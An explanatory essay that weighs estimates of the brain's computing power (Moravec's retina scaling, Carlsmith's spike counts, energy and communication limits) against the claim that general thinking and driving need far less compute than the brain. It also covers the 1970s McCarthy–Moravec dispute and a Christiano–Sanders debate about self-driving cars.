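# Does human-level thinking need much less computing power than the brain uses, and are sensing and movement the harder part?

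## The claim and the measures of computing power it rests on

Forecasts of artificial intelligence often use the human brain as a benchmark. Researchers estimate how many arithmetic operations per second would be enough to do what the brain does, then ask when computers that fast will exist and what they will cost. Some forecasters think this method overestimates the computing power needed. They point out that a computer small enough to fit in a car can drive it, although driving occupies a good part of a person's brain, and infer that general thinking may also need far less computing power than the brain has. A related claim is that a robot's sensors and actuators, the parts that feel and move, are harder to engineer than its thinking.

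Laid out as premises, the argument runs like this:

1. Researchers can estimate the brain's computing power, at least to within a few orders of magnitude (factors of ten).
2. Single tasks such as driving run on far less computing power than the brain devotes to them.
3. General thinking may therefore also need far less than the brain has.
4. What then remains hard is sensing and moving.

The step from driving to thinking in general is the weakest. A driving program can leave out nearly everything else a driver can do, such as follow a conversation or plan a holiday. If that breadth is what requires so much computing power, every narrow task could need little of it while general thinking still needs a lot. The comparison for driving is also less certain than it looks, because it depends on guesses about the whole brain's computing power and the fraction of it that a driver uses for driving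 (the brain share). A tenfold error in either guess changes the result tenfold.

The premise about sensing and moving can be true even if general thinking needs as much computing power as the brain has, or more. If thinking took a building full of processors, they could control a robot by radio, and the robot might still have clumsy hands with no sense of touch. Showing that thinking needs little computing power would not show that hands are hard to build, so the premise needs separate evidence from engineering.

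### The units

A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is one addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two numbers stored as digits and an exponent, much like scientific notation. FLOP/s means FLOPs per second. Carlsmith's 2020 report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, put Nvidia's V100 at roughly 1e14 (a 1 followed by 14 zeros) FLOP/s. The V100 is a data-centre processor that cost about $10,000 at the time.

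Makers of chips for cars and robots usually quote TOPS (trillions of operations per second) instead, and these are mostly low-precision operations. An 8-bit whole number can take 256 values, while a standard 32-bit floating-point number has about four billion possible bit patterns. Circuits that multiply 8-bit numbers are much smaller, so more of them fit on a chip, which raises the advertised figure. A chip rated at 100 TOPS performs 1e14 operations per second, but that is not the same as 1e14 FLOP/s. Many trained neural networks work nearly as well with low-precision numbers, but calculations that depend on fine differences do not. *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (Byrnes, 2023) gives 8.3e13 FLOP/s for the RTX 4090, a gaming graphics card, and quotes up to 1e15 low-precision operations per second for graphics processors of about the same date. Most of this twelvefold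 difference could come from the choice of unit.

A fast processor is useless without enough memory to hold the data it works on. Carlsmith mentions a brain simulation by the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich that would have needed 10,000 terabytes to store the strengths of all its synapses, the connections between neurons. Izhikevich did not have that much memory, so the program rebuilt the simulated anatomy at every time step. To some extent, a program can use less memory by doing more computation, or do less computation by using more memory.

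Memory bandwidth, the number of bytes per second that a processor can fetch from its memory, is a separate limit from FLOP/s. For the RTX 4090 it is 1e12 bytes per second. A chip with that bandwidth that can do 1e15 operations per second has to use each byte about a thousand times to keep all its arithmetic circuitry busy. If a program had to read 10 gigabytes of stored knowledge for every step of thought, this card could manage at most 100 steps per second, whatever its FLOP/s. Carlsmith assumes that memory and bandwidth are adequate, and warns that a FLOP/s estimate therefore doesn't show which actual computers would be sufficient.

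Running compute is the speed needed to operate a finished system in real time, and training compute is the total number of operations used to make it learn. ResNet-152, an image-recognition network, takes about 1e10 FLOP to classify one picture and took about 1e19 to train, a billion times as much. The claim that thinking needs little computing power is about running compute. A modest computer might run a mind that only a far more powerful one could have trained. Byrnes points out that the gap is much smaller in people. Raising a newborn into a 20-year-old engineer takes about 20 times the computing of one year of that engineer's work, whereas one extrapolation from language models puts the same ratio at several hundred million. Byrnes has no good explanation for the difference.

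### Three meanings of "needs"

When people say how much computing power a task needs, they may mean the least that any possible software could use, which nobody may ever achieve. They may instead mean what mature software will use after years of work on efficiency, or what the first working system uses, which will probably be wasteful.

Such figures can vary widely for the same task, as the Super Nintendo of 1990 shows. The console ran at about 3 megahertz. Byrnes relates that personal computers of the 1990s with 25-megahertz processors could imitate it well enough to play the games, while a programmer who wanted a perfectly faithful imitation struggled to make it run in real time at 3 gigahertz, a thousand times the console's own speed. Someone who knew only the faithful version would have greatly overestimated the computing power needed to play the games.

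Estimates of the computing power needed for human-level thinking can differ widely even when they seem to be about the same thing. Byrnes considers an artificial general intelligence (AGI) that can do science as well as the mathematician John von Neumann, three years after it is widely known how to build one. He gives a 75% chance that one gaming computer with an RTX 4090 would run it at human speed, and he regards 1e14 FLOP/s as a very conservative upper bound. On the forecasting site Metaculus, 108 people gave a median estimate of 3e17 FLOP/s for human-parity AGI five years after its first demonstration. That is 3,000 times Byrnes's upper bound, even though it allows two more years for the software to improve.

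Byrnes suspects that the two figures describe different machines. The Metaculus test is much easier to pass than matching von Neumann, and a language model scaled up by brute force might pass it but need enormous computing power to run. He thinks a machine that matched von Neumann would need important new ideas, and would then run on little computing power. The more capable system therefore gets the lower figure, which makes sense only if one shares his expectation about the new ideas. The disagreement is at least partly about the route to AGI, so FLOP/s figures alone cannot settle it.

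Byrnes also considers the view that only the first systems matter, and that those will barely run on the world's largest computing clusters. He doubts it, because far more people experiment on small clusters than on giant ones, and a university group or a start-up could find the key method first. That could happen, but an estimate of the brain's computing power doesn't make it likely, because there is no limit to how much computing power a first system could waste.

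Carlsmith estimates that 1e15 FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to match the human brain, given the right software, "which may be very hard to create". This is an estimate of what would suffice, so if it is correct, the minimum is at or below it. The dispute over general thinking is about how far below. Jacob Cannell, quoted on the page *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom*, sees little room for improvement because brains are already so efficient per cycle that even a superintelligence could not think much faster than an artificial brain on equivalent hardware at the same clock rate. One reply there is that builders can simply add more hardware. That may be a good answer about superintelligence, but it concedes the point at issue here, which is whether the same thinking can be done with less hardware.

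### McCarthy against Moravec

The dispute goes back to Stanford in the 1970s. John McCarthy, a founder of artificial intelligence research, held that existing computers were fast enough for human-level intelligence and that only ideas were missing. He joked that the field needed "2 Newtons and 3 Einsteins". His student Hans Moravec was trying to get a computer to see. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec (2004) recalls that the laboratory's mainframe, a PDP-10 that executed about one million instructions per second (1 MIPS), was far too slow for even simple stereo vision in real time. The rest of the nervous system's work was even further out of reach.

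Moravec (1976), in *The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE*, estimated how far the PDP-10 computer fell short of human vision. One of the simplest operations in image processing is to subtract from each point of a picture the average of its surroundings. This took the PDP-10 at least 10 seconds on a picture of 256 by 256 points, so a picture of a million points would take 160 seconds. Moravec assumed that the human visual system handles ten million-point images a second and performs about a thousand such operations on each. By that estimate, the PDP-10 was 1.6 million times too slow. He then reduced the figure by a factor of about ten, because a program need not apply every operation to every part of the picture, and concluded that matching human vision would take the power of 100,000 PDP-10s.

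McCarthy (1976) replied within three weeks, in *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec*. He doubted that the ideas of the day would produce human-level intelligence even with a billion times the processing power, and thought that the computers of the time could achieve it if programmed well enough. He argued that if speed were the only thing missing, a slow computer should still be able to see, slowly. By Moravec's own figures, fully processing one picture would take 160,000 seconds, or just under two days, and Moravec had already used several times that much computer time. On the newer KL-10 it would take about nine hours. McCarthy concluded that it should already be possible to demonstrate the brute-force solution to vision.

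The argument is good, and it shows that speed was not the only thing missing. But it weakens Moravec's case for faster machines less, because that case was largely about how researchers find ideas. He compared the problem to flight, where designing an aeroplane with a feeble engine is extremely hard, but with enough power even a roof shingle will fly, and people can work out the aerodynamics afterwards from experience with bad aeroplanes. A researcher who waits two days for each picture can try very few schemes. McCarthy partly agreed, writing that the shortest path to artificial intelligence might well include the million-fold increase that Moravec wanted.

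With that concession, McCarthy and Moravec hardly contradicted each other, because McCarthy was talking about what the best possible program could do on a PDP-10 and Moravec about what it would take to get a working program. Events in the 1990s favoured Moravec on his own question. He reports that the computing power available to robots stayed near 1 MIPS for decades and reached 100 MIPS on expensive workstations by the mid-1990s, and that robots then began to succeed at tasks such as driving long distances fast. McCarthy (2007), in *WHAT IS ARTIFICIAL INTELLIGENCE?*, still thought the computers of thirty years earlier had been fast enough "if only we knew how to program them", and took heavy computation as a sign that a program's designers did not understand the task. No success on faster hardware could refute that view, which is as much a weakness as a strength. Some still hold this position.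 *[Prediction] We are in an Algorithmic Overhang, Part 2*, for example, attributes the absence of superintelligence to missing theory and gives better than even odds that a start-up could eventually run a superintelligence on off-the-shelf chips.

In his 1976 comments, McCarthy wrote that the computers of the time could reach human-level intelligence and "perhaps" human-level vision, suggesting he was less sure about vision. Moravec distinguished reasoning from sensing much more sharply. In *Ripples and Puddles*, he wrote that the belief that hardware suffices and only concepts are missing can seem plausible for reasoning but is "preposterous for sensing", because eyes and ears take in megabytes of raw data every second.

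### The 286 and the home computer of 1995

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher on the risks of AI, has made the most extreme version of the low-compute claim. In a written conversation in late 2021, the AI researcher Richard Ngo asked him how much more people could get out of existing hardware through better algorithms alone. Yudkowsky answered that a superintelligence could probably get human-equivalent intelligence at human speed out of a 286, an Intel chip from 1982, though it "might possibly have less fine motor control". He added that he would not be surprised if the best humans could eventually do was AGI on a home computer from 1995, and that getting fairly close to that might take a hundred years or a thousand.

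Ngo had instead meant a decade or so of human research with hardware held fixed. He cited an OpenAI measurement of a 44-fold gain in efficiency over seven years. At that pace, ten years would give a factor of about 220, but a home computer of 1995 managed perhaps 1e8 FLOP/s, seven orders of magnitude below Carlsmith's figure for the brain. Yudkowsky replied that gains on a fixed algorithm often look small beside the gains from switching to a different one. The two had now discussed what a superintelligence could write, what humanity might write in the very long run, and what researchers might write by the early 2030s, and only the last of these has much to do with forecasting.

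Byrnes knows of no written justification for either of Yudkowsky's figures and repeats two objections to the 286. The first is that seeing in real time takes at least a few operations on every pixel of every frame, which is already more than the chip can do. A small grey picture of 320 by 240 pixels, thirty times a second, comes to 2.3 million pixels per second. A 286 at 12.5 megahertz has about five clock cycles for each pixel, and a single multiplication takes more than ten. But a program could look at one pixel in sixteen, find the object that matters, and then examine only the small patch around it, which would leave more than 80 cycles for each pixel it examines. The pixel count therefore does not rule out vision on a 286, though the vision would be poor.

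Memory is the more serious problem. A 286 can address at most 16 megabytes, and no software can fit more information than that into it. Byrnes's hunch is that the world is too complicated for 16 megabytes of knowledge to support human-level performance, and that the chip is too slow to compensate by working things out afresh each time. He first guessed that an adult brain stores up to about 10 gigabytes, some 600 times as much, and later raised that upper limit to 100 gigabytes. *Thoughts on Hardware limits to Prevent AGI?* suggests that it should be possible to prove that a computer with 512 kilobytes of memory cannot handle fluent human language, but the suggestion is not a proof, and 512 kilobytes is a thirty-second of what the 286 can address.

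Earlier in the same conversation, Yudkowsky objected to basing forecasts on the brain at all. He argued that we know in detail how people and computers use energy, and that the two quantities have so little to do with each other that nobody would estimate one from the other. He expects that anyone who knew how the first AGI used computation would drop the comparison with the brain's computing for the same reason. If he is right, even a perfectly accurate estimate of the brain's FLOP/s could be a bad guide to what a machine will need.

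## Estimates of the brain's computing power

### Moravec's retina

The retina, the thin layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, is one of the best-understood parts of the nervous system, and robot-vision programs perform some of the same functions. Moravec (1998), in *Brains, Eyes and Computers*, used this overlap to estimate the computing power of the whole brain.

About a million nerve fibres lead from the retina to the brain. Each one reports on a small patch of the image and signals differences in brightness, either between neighbouring points (an edge) or between one moment and the next (a motion). Moravec counted this as a million detections per image and assumed ten images per second. Robot-vision programs took about 100 instructions to make one such detection, so the retina's work comes to

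1,000,000 detections × 100 instructions × 10 images per second = 1e9 instructions per second,

or 1,000 MIPS. The brain has about 100,000 times the retina's volume, and multiplying by that factor gives 1e14 instructions per second.

Moravec's estimate works out to 1,000 instructions per second for each of the brain's 100 billion neurons. He admitted that this is probably too few to simulate a neuron, which can fire 1,000 finely timed pulses in a second. His figure is for efficient programs that reproduce the combined effect of about a thousand neurons without imitating each one.

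Moravec also checked his estimate against the brain's memory capacity. If each of the brain's 100 trillion synapses stores about one byte, the brain holds 100 million megabytes. Computers have long had about one megabyte of memory per MIPS, so this implies 100 million MIPS, which matches his estimate. The match is weak support, since Moravec himself says computers have that ratio because it suits the pace at which people work with them.

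Moravec's figure of 1e14 was his third estimate. In the early 1970s, he compared the number of switching operations in the brain with the number in computer circuits and got about 1e12 per second. For his 1988 book *Mind Children*, he started from the retina and scaled up by the number of neurons, which by his own account gave 1e13 (Carlsmith's survey of the literature lists 1e14 for the book). Ten years later he scaled up by volume instead, because neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina, and got 1e14. His estimate for the retina stayed at 1e9, so the last tenfold increase came entirely from scaling by volume instead of neuron count.

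In the 1980s he predicted that a $10,000 computer would reach 1e13 operations per second by about 2020 or 2030. By 2020, the V100 offered ten times that speed for about the same price. This confirms his extrapolation of computer prices, but does not show whether 1e13 was the right figure for a brain.

Carlsmith worked out what happens to Moravec's estimate when one scales by other quantities:

| Scaled by | Brain as a multiple of the retina | Result for the whole brain |
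|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 1e3 to 1e4 | 1e12 to 1e13 |
| Energy use | 4e3 | 4e12 |
| Mass or volume | 4e3 to 1e5 | 4e12 to 1e14 |
| Synapses | 1e5 to 1e6 | 1e14 to 1e15 |

Even the volume of the retina is uncertain. Moravec described it as less than a centimetre square and half a millimetre thick. Rahul Sarpeshkar, an engineer whose measurements Carlsmith also uses, gives an area of 2,500 square millimetres and a thickness of 0.16 millimetres, which makes 0.4 cubic centimetres. With that figure, the brain's volume of 1,500 cubic centimetres is less than 4,000 times the retina's, and Moravec's estimate of 1e14 falls to about 4e12.

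Anders Sandberg, a researcher on brain emulation, objected that the retina and the brain are too different to compare by volume, and preferred to count neurons. The retina also probably changes less with experience than the rest of the brain, and its circuits have fewer connections and less feedback. Moravec thought evolution might instead have packed more computation into the retina than into average brain tissue, because vision matters so much to survival.

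The starting figure of 1e9 may also be too low, because the retina does more than detect edges and motion. It anticipates where a moving object will be, adjusts to different levels of light, and suppresses vision during rapid eye movements. Carlsmith looked at two neural networks trained to predict the firing of the retina's output cells. He roughly estimated that they need 1e7 to 1e8 FLOP/s per cell, while Moravec allowed 1,000. Scaled up to the whole brain, these estimates imply between 1e16 and 1e20 FLOP/s.

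Those retina models probably use more computing power than they need. One of them uses about 2e10 FLOP/s on images of 50 by 50 pixels, while an efficient image-recognition network can name the objects in much larger colour pictures, ten times a second, with about 1e10 FLOP/s. Such a network has to detect edges along the way, so detecting edges must take far less computing power than the retina models suggest. The retina models also had a harder task than Moravec's programs, since they had to reproduce the firing of individual cells.

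Carlsmith calls this approach the functional method. It takes the computing power an existing machine uses to do the job of one part of the brain and scales it up to the whole brain. He trusts this method less than a direct count of the brain's signals.

### Counting spikes

Carlsmith, who trained in philosophy, consulted more than 30 experts for his report. He warns that the people who agreed to talk to him may lean towards low estimates. He gives most weight to the "mechanistic method", which estimates how much arithmetic is needed to reproduce the effects of the brain's signals.

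A neuron sends out a brief electrical pulse, called a spike, which travels along its output fibre to the synapses. At each synapse the spike slightly raises or lowers the voltage of the next neuron. If that neuron's voltage passes a threshold, it fires a spike of its own. The main calculation is

1e14 to 1e15 synapses × 0.1 to 1 spikes per second × 1 to 100 FLOP per spike = 1e13 to 1e17 FLOP/s.

The number of synapses is based on roughly 100 billion neurons with 1,000 to 10,000 synapses each. Carlsmith uses a lower firing rate than many older estimates, some of which assumed 100 spikes per second, mainly because spikes use a lot of energy. He relies on a 2003 calculation by Peter Lennie, who estimated an average of 0.16 spikes per second in the cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain. Lennie found that at 1.8 spikes per second, the spikes would use more energy than the whole brain normally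 consumes. Direct recordings often show higher rates, but electrodes tend to pick up the most active cells and miss those that rarely fire.

The low figure of 1 FLOP per spike covers a single addition of the synapse's strength to the receiving neuron's voltage. Carlsmith guesses that 8-bit precision would be enough for this. In a real synapse, a spike's effect rises and fades over some milliseconds, and Sarpeshkar allows 40 FLOP to reproduce that. Carlsmith's high figure of 100 FLOP covers this and leaves some room for processes that nobody yet understands.

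A program must also work out when each neuron fires. This may take a significant amount of computing even though the brain has at least a thousand times fewer neurons than synapses, because the program may have to update every neuron a thousand times a second, while it updates a synapse only when a spike arrives. With a simple model by Izhikevich, which takes 13 FLOP per neuron per millisecond, simulating all the brain's neurons takes about 1e15 FLOP/s. With the Hodgkin-Huxley model, a classic set of equations for the currents that flow through a neuron's membrane, the total is about 1e17 FLOP/s. Carlsmith thinks this model is more detailed than necessary.

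Learning is one of his largest uncertainties, because neuroscientists disagree on how the brain does it. If it resembles the usual way of training artificial networks, it would roughly double the computing power needed to run the same network without learning. Several of the experts were sympathetic to allowing 1 to 100 FLOP per spike, which fits inside the range. The growth of new connections adds little because it is slow. In adult mice, only 3% to 5% of dendritic spines, the tiny outgrowths that carry many synapses, disappeared and formed over two weeks.

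The brain also has other signals, but reproducing most of them seems to take little computing power. Some chemicals diffuse slowly through the tissue and act on whole groups of cells. Glia, the brain's other main type of cell, are about as numerous as neurons and play some part in processing information, but by one estimate each uses only about 3% as much energy as a neuron.

The assumption that matters most is that a synapse needs no computation between spikes. If a program had to update every synapse once a millisecond, it would need 1e17 to 1e18 FLOP/s even at 1 FLOP per update. Carlsmith treats this as an engineering problem, which is reasonable when estimating what is possible in principle. But many of today's chips still spend time multiplying by zero, so an estimate that relies on this assumption is a less reliable guide to what they could do.

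Having enough FLOP/s to simulate a nervous system is not sufficient to reproduce its behavior. The worm *Caenorhabditis elegans* has 302 neurons, and biologists have had a map of their connections since 1986. Simulating all of them with the Hodgkin-Huxley model would take less than 1e9 FLOP/s, about 300,000 times less than a V100 provides. Yet by 2020 nobody had built a simulation that behaved like the real worm across a wide range of situations, because researchers did not know enough about what the neurons do.

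### Limits from energy and communication

Carlsmith's third approach, the limit method, relies on Landauer's principle, a result in physics that sets a minimum on the heat a computer gives off when it erases information. Suppose a memory cell holds either a 0 or a 1, and the computer resets it to 0 whichever it held. Two possible states have become one, so the cell's disorder has fallen. Under the second law of thermodynamics, total disorder cannot fall, so the surroundings must become more disordered by taking in heat.

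Erasing a bit at body temperature takes at least about 3e-21 joules. The brain runs on about 20 watts, or 20 joules per second, so it can erase at most about 7e21 bits per second. Ordinary arithmetic routinely erases bits. For example, if a computer adds 58 and 23 and keeps only the answer, 81, the two original numbers can't be recovered. An 8-bit operation erases at least eight bits in this way, so even a perfect conventional computer with the brain's power supply could do at most about 9e20 such operations per second.

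This figure is not a strict upper limit. In principle, a machine can compute in steps that lose no information, and Landauer's principle sets no minimum energy for those steps. If the brain worked that way, matching it might take more than 7e21 FLOP/s.

Carlsmith thinks this very unlikely, mainly because brain tissue uses far more energy than the minimum. A single spike in the cortex gives off more than ten billion times the heat that physics requires to erase one bit. Paul Christiano, a technical adviser on the report, was very confident that the brain needs at least ten molecules of ATP, its chemical fuel, to do as much useful computing as one FLOP. The brain uses at most about 2e20 of these molecules per second, which would lower the ceiling to 2e19 FLOP/s. Christiano's figure is a judgement about how efficient biology could be, so this ceiling is much less secure than the one based on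 Landauer's principle. Both ceilings are far above 1e15 FLOP/s and rule out only the highest estimates.

The energy argument cannot support a high estimate either. In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, Byrnes points out that a nerve fibre uses energy in proportion to its length just to carry a signal, so the brain could spend much of its 20 watts on moving signals rather than on computing.

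The communication method compares how fast brains and computers move information. Christiano roughly estimated that the brain sends 1e11 bytes per second between nearby neurons and 1e9 over long distances. A V100 chip moves 1e12 bytes per second to and from its memory and 3e11 to other chips. If the chip is better at communication and its designers balanced communication against arithmetic about as well as evolution did, its 1e14 FLOP/s may at least match the brain's computing power.

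The research group AI Impacts made another comparison of this kind and got a different result, between 1e16 and 3e17 FLOP/s for the brain. It treated each spike that crosses a synapse as one step in a search through a network, a task that engineers use to test supercomputers, and then applied the ratio of FLOP/s to search steps found in eight top supercomputers. Carlsmith did not check either estimate closely and gives them little weight. They differ by a factor of 100 or more, and both depend on the doubtful assumption that evolution and chip designers faced similar trade-offs.

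### Why less might be enough

Carlsmith reached his figure of 1e15 FLOP/s by weighing the four methods together, and he gave less than a 10% chance that more than 1e21 FLOP/s is required. Both numbers are his own judgements, and he calls the evidence far from settled.

He compares the task to working out how many bricks a new bridge needs by studying an old one. If the old bridge contains 100,000 bricks, 100,000 are enough, but a better design might need far fewer. Christiano expected that for at least some tasks, the brain uses most of its resources and works in nearly the most efficient way possible. The minimum computing power for those tasks would be close to what the brain uses. If general thinking is one of them, software cannot do it with much less computing power than the brain.

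Byrnes thinks much less than 1e15 FLOP/s would be enough. He starts from Carlsmith's calculation but uses 1e14 synapses, because only some kinds of neuron have thousands of synapses each. He also prefers a firing rate closer to 0.1 than 1 spike per second and sees no need for more than 1 FLOP per spike, which gives at most 1e13 to 1e14 FLOP/s.

He then argues that even this estimate is too high, because it measures the computation needed to imitate neurons. A laptop can multiply two numbers directly in a few clock cycles. It can also simulate a pocket calculator's chip, transistor by transistor, while the simulated calculator multiplies them, but getting the same answer this way takes orders of magnitude longer because the laptop has to keep track of thousands of components. Byrnes expects that programmers who understood how the brain learns could write the same procedure directly for a computer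 chip. He would therefore reduce the estimate by a factor of perhaps 100, though he says he offers no justification for that number. The result would be between 1e11 and 1e12, which is why he calls 1e14 a very conservative upper bound.

Carlsmith gives examples of how large such a factor can be. A V100 has about 20 billion transistors and runs at about a billion clock cycles per second. Someone who did not know how it worked might allow one FLOP per transistor per cycle and arrive at 2e19 FLOP/s, which is 200,000 times what the chip can do. Programmers also simulated the transistors of the 6502, an old microprocessor that ran at about 1 megahertz. On a computer with a clock speed of about 1 gigahertz, the simulated chip ran at only 1 kilohertz, about a millionth of the computer's own clock speed.

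An estimate of 1 FLOP per spike is already much simpler than a transistor-by-transistor simulation, because it leaves out the chemistry of the synapse and the currents in the membrane and counts only one addition. Artificial neural networks use about as much arithmetic for each connection, and for them this arithmetic is the computation itself. To reduce the estimate by another factor of 100, one has to assume that the brain uses many synapses to do the work of one.

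There is some evidence that a computer could match human thinking with less computing power than the brain uses. Neurons are noisy, so the brain may use a whole group of them to represent a single quantity reliably, which a digital chip would not need to do. In recordings from living brains, the activity of local networks of thousands of neurons seems to vary in only about ten independent ways. Carlsmith put this apparent redundancy first on his list of things to investigate further and said it could make the computing power required much smaller. But he also warned that a model built at the wrong level of detail might leave out something essential.

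Byrnes's other argument concerns the cerebellum, a dense structure at the back of the brain that is important for controlling movement. He thinks the whole cerebellum exists to compensate for how slowly signals travel along nerves. Signals travel much faster in a chip, so a machine might not need an equivalent. Reports of people without a cerebellum whose intelligence was only mildly affected support this. However, other researchers dispute some of these reports, and many people without a cerebellum have serious difficulties with movement or thinking.

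Leaving out the cerebellum would save little computing power, even if Byrnes is right about its purpose. The cerebellum contains most of the brain's neurons, but it makes up only about a tenth of the brain's mass and uses less than a tenth of its energy. Most of its neurons are small and have comparatively few synapses, and synapses account for much of the computing power in Carlsmith's calculation.

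### Why it might take more

The main argument for a higher estimate is that a single neuron may do more than add up its inputs. A neuron receives most of its signals on branching fibres called dendrites, which can combine the signals before they reach the cell body.

Modeling separate processing in a neuron's branches need not take much more computing power. Suppose a neuron has 1,000 inputs. Adding them up and applying one simple non-linear function, such as a threshold, takes about 1,010 FLOP. If ten branches each add up 100 inputs and apply a function before the cell body combines the results, the total is 1,120 FLOP. Even with as many branches as inputs, the total would rise only about elevenfold. But these figures assume that the program processes every input at every step. Carlsmith's main estimate counts only the spikes that arrive, which are rare. If a program had to recalculate 100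 or 1,000 branches every millisecond, even when no spike had arrived, that estimate could rise by a factor of 100 or 1,000.

The most striking evidence for complex neurons comes from a 2020 study by Beniaguev and colleagues, which Carlsmith discusses. They trained artificial networks to predict the output of a detailed computer model of one cortical neuron. Accurate prediction required a seven-layer network, which takes about 2e10 FLOP/s to run, or 2e21 FLOP/s for 100 billion neurons. When they removed the effect of NMDA receptors, a far smaller network with a single hidden layer was enough, so most of the difficulty came from those receptors.

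The figure of 2e21 is probably much too high. It is based on treating every neuron as a large cortical cell, but the cortex has only about 16 billion neurons. Counting only those gives about 3e20. The network also had to predict the timing of individual spikes to the millisecond, a precision the brain may not need, and Beniaguev and colleagues themselves thought a smaller network might be enough. Carlsmith adds that the computing needed to predict a system is a poor measure of what the system can compute. For example, predicting a hurricane may take a supercomputer, but that doesn't mean a hurricane can do the supercomputer's work.

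Beniaguev and colleagues proposed a test that would avoid this last objection. They suggested teaching a living neuron a task that such a network can do, like recognising handwritten digits. Christiano was very sceptical that one neuron could do this. If one did, it would be strong evidence that Carlsmith's range is too low.

Other high estimates are similar. Tim Dettmers, who also allowed for computation in the dendrites, reached 1e21 FLOP/s in 2015, and the forecasters Ari Allyn-Feuer and Ted Sanders put the figure at 1e20 to 1e21. Some estimates are far higher because they assume a much more detailed simulation. Sandberg and the philosopher Nick Bostrom calculated in 2008 that simulating the random behaviour of every molecule in the brain would take 1e43 FLOP/s, but that figure is almost no help in estimating how much computing power thinking requires.

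Memory could be a more serious obstacle than arithmetic. If each synapse needs one byte, the brain's synapses need 100 to 1,000 terabytes, which would take 3,000 to 30,000 V100s to store. The program must also fetch a synapse's strength each time a spike arrives. At 1e13 to 1e15 spikes per second, this means at least 1e13 bytes per second, which is ten times the memory bandwidth of the RTX 4090, and possibly a thousand times. Even the lowest spike count in Carlsmith's calculation would therefore exceed the card's memory bandwidth, although its arithmetic could handle that count easily.

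Byrnes avoids this problem by arguing that the brain stores far less knowledge than its number of synapses suggests, so a program could store it compactly. He lists being wrong about this among the likelier ways his whole estimate could fail. Cannell, who read a draft, objected that compressing the brain's memory would increase the arithmetic needed to use it. Byrnes replied that language models already store knowledge compactly and do not seem to use more computation per thought than the brain does. That reply depends on a rough guess about how much of a language model's computation counts as one thought.

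### How the brain divides its neurons

A task's brain share depends on the sizes of the regions it uses. From the counts that Carlsmith cites, the brain's main parts are:

| Part of the brain | Neurons | Share of neurons | Share of mass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cerebellum | 69 billion | 80% | 10% |
| Cerebral cortex | 16 billion | 19% | 82% |
| Everything else | about 1 billion | about 1% | about 8% |

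Byrnes puts the cerebellum at half of the brain's neurons, which is well below this count.

Vision takes up a large part of the cortex. Carlsmith estimates that the primary visual cortex, the first cortical area to receive signals from the eyes, has 0.3% to 3% of the brain's neurons. For all the visual areas together he uses 1% to 10%, but he calls this a guess and says the upper end looks high. Byrnes gives the visual areas 18% of the cortex. If that share holds for both neurons and mass, the visual areas have about 3% of the brain's neurons but about 15% of its mass. Mass is probably the better guide, because counting neurons gives too much weight to the small cells of the cerebellum.

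The choice of measure matters even more for movement. If the whole cerebellum is counted toward movement, movement takes up at least 80% of the brain's neurons, but the cerebellum adds only 10% of the brain's mass. Counting all of it overstates movement's share, since damage to the cerebellum can also impair thinking.

Brain regions also do more than one job. In one experiment on the primary visual cortex of mice, the same neurons responded both to what the animal saw and to how it was moving. In another, the response to an identical image depended on where the mouse thought it was in a virtual corridor. A task therefore uses part of the activity of many regions, and the size of any one region is only a rough measure of the task's share of the brain. Carlsmith suggests that the fraction of spikes or signalling energy that a task accounts for might be a better measure, though still a loose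 one.

These uncertainties multiply. If vision uses 3% to 15% of the brain and the whole brain is equivalent to 1e13 to 1e17 FLOP/s, human vision corresponds to between 3e11 and 1.5e16 FLOP/s, a 50,000-fold range. This range does not include the uncertainty about how much of a person's vision is used in driving a car.

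## How much computing power driving takes

In 2023 Paul Christiano, who had advised Carlsmith on the brain's energy limits, used self-driving cars to argue against the highest estimates of the brain's computing power. He was debating online with Ted Sanders, who with Ari Allyn-Feuer had put the brain at 1e20 to 1e21 FLOP/s and thought AGI by 2043 very unlikely. As Christiano read them, they gave a 60% chance that researchers would have the right algorithms by 2043 and, if so, a 20% chance that matching a brain would take only 1e17 FLOP/s, a thousandth of their low estimate. Together, those make a 12% chance.

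Christiano then turned to driving, which requires perception, prediction, planning and control. Brains are well adapted to all of these, so he counted driving as a tenth of a brain, or 1e16 FLOP/s if a whole brain is 1e17. He thought existing self-driving cars used closer to 1e14. He argued that if matching a brain with 1e17 was unlikely, driving with a hundredth of 1e16 should have been nearly impossible, and Sanders ought to have been "pretty much shocked" if such cars could work with any amount of training data.

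Christiano also suspected that Sanders was using the same evidence more than once. Sanders and Allyn-Feuer had cited the slow progress of self-driving as a sign that algorithms were inadequate, and Sanders cited it again as a sign that machines might learn slowly. Their brain estimate also seemed to imply that the cars had too little hardware. Any one of these problems would explain why driving was hard. Sanders answered that he had never said the hardware was too weak, and Christiano conceded that he had inferred this from their brain estimate and his own guess that a driver uses more than 1% of the brain.

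Sanders called the argument excellent and admitted that part of his resistance was instinct. He replied that the cars were not doing what a human driver does, even if their crash rates were close to human. He said they took far longer to learn, could not explain what they had done, and struggled with crowded parking lots, unfamiliar signs, unmapped routes, heavy snow, and rare events such as a firefighter waving traffic past a burning car. He thought the missing abilities might take orders of magnitude more computing power, but said he really didn't know.

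Sanders imagined training a person and a car over and over on the road from A to B. The car might become the better driver on that road, but the person would do far better on a new road from C to D, because people bring a general model of the world with them. He suggested that brittle driving might take 0.1% of a brain and robust driving 10%.

That's a good distinction, but it doesn't resolve the problem with his brain estimate. Even 0.1% of 1e20 FLOP/s is 1e17 FLOP/s, a thousand times what Christiano thought the cars used. Either the cars' software was already far more efficient than the brain, or the brain estimate was too high.

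Sanders also said in his defence that he had allowed a very wide range because his forecast concerned the first AGIs, which he expected to be horribly inefficient. For driving, he similarly took 1% of his brain estimate, or 1e18 to 1e19, and widened it to between 1e14 and 1e23, a range of nine orders of magnitude that could have included almost any car. The cars fell at the bottom of this range, which he said would make him "surprised but not stunned".

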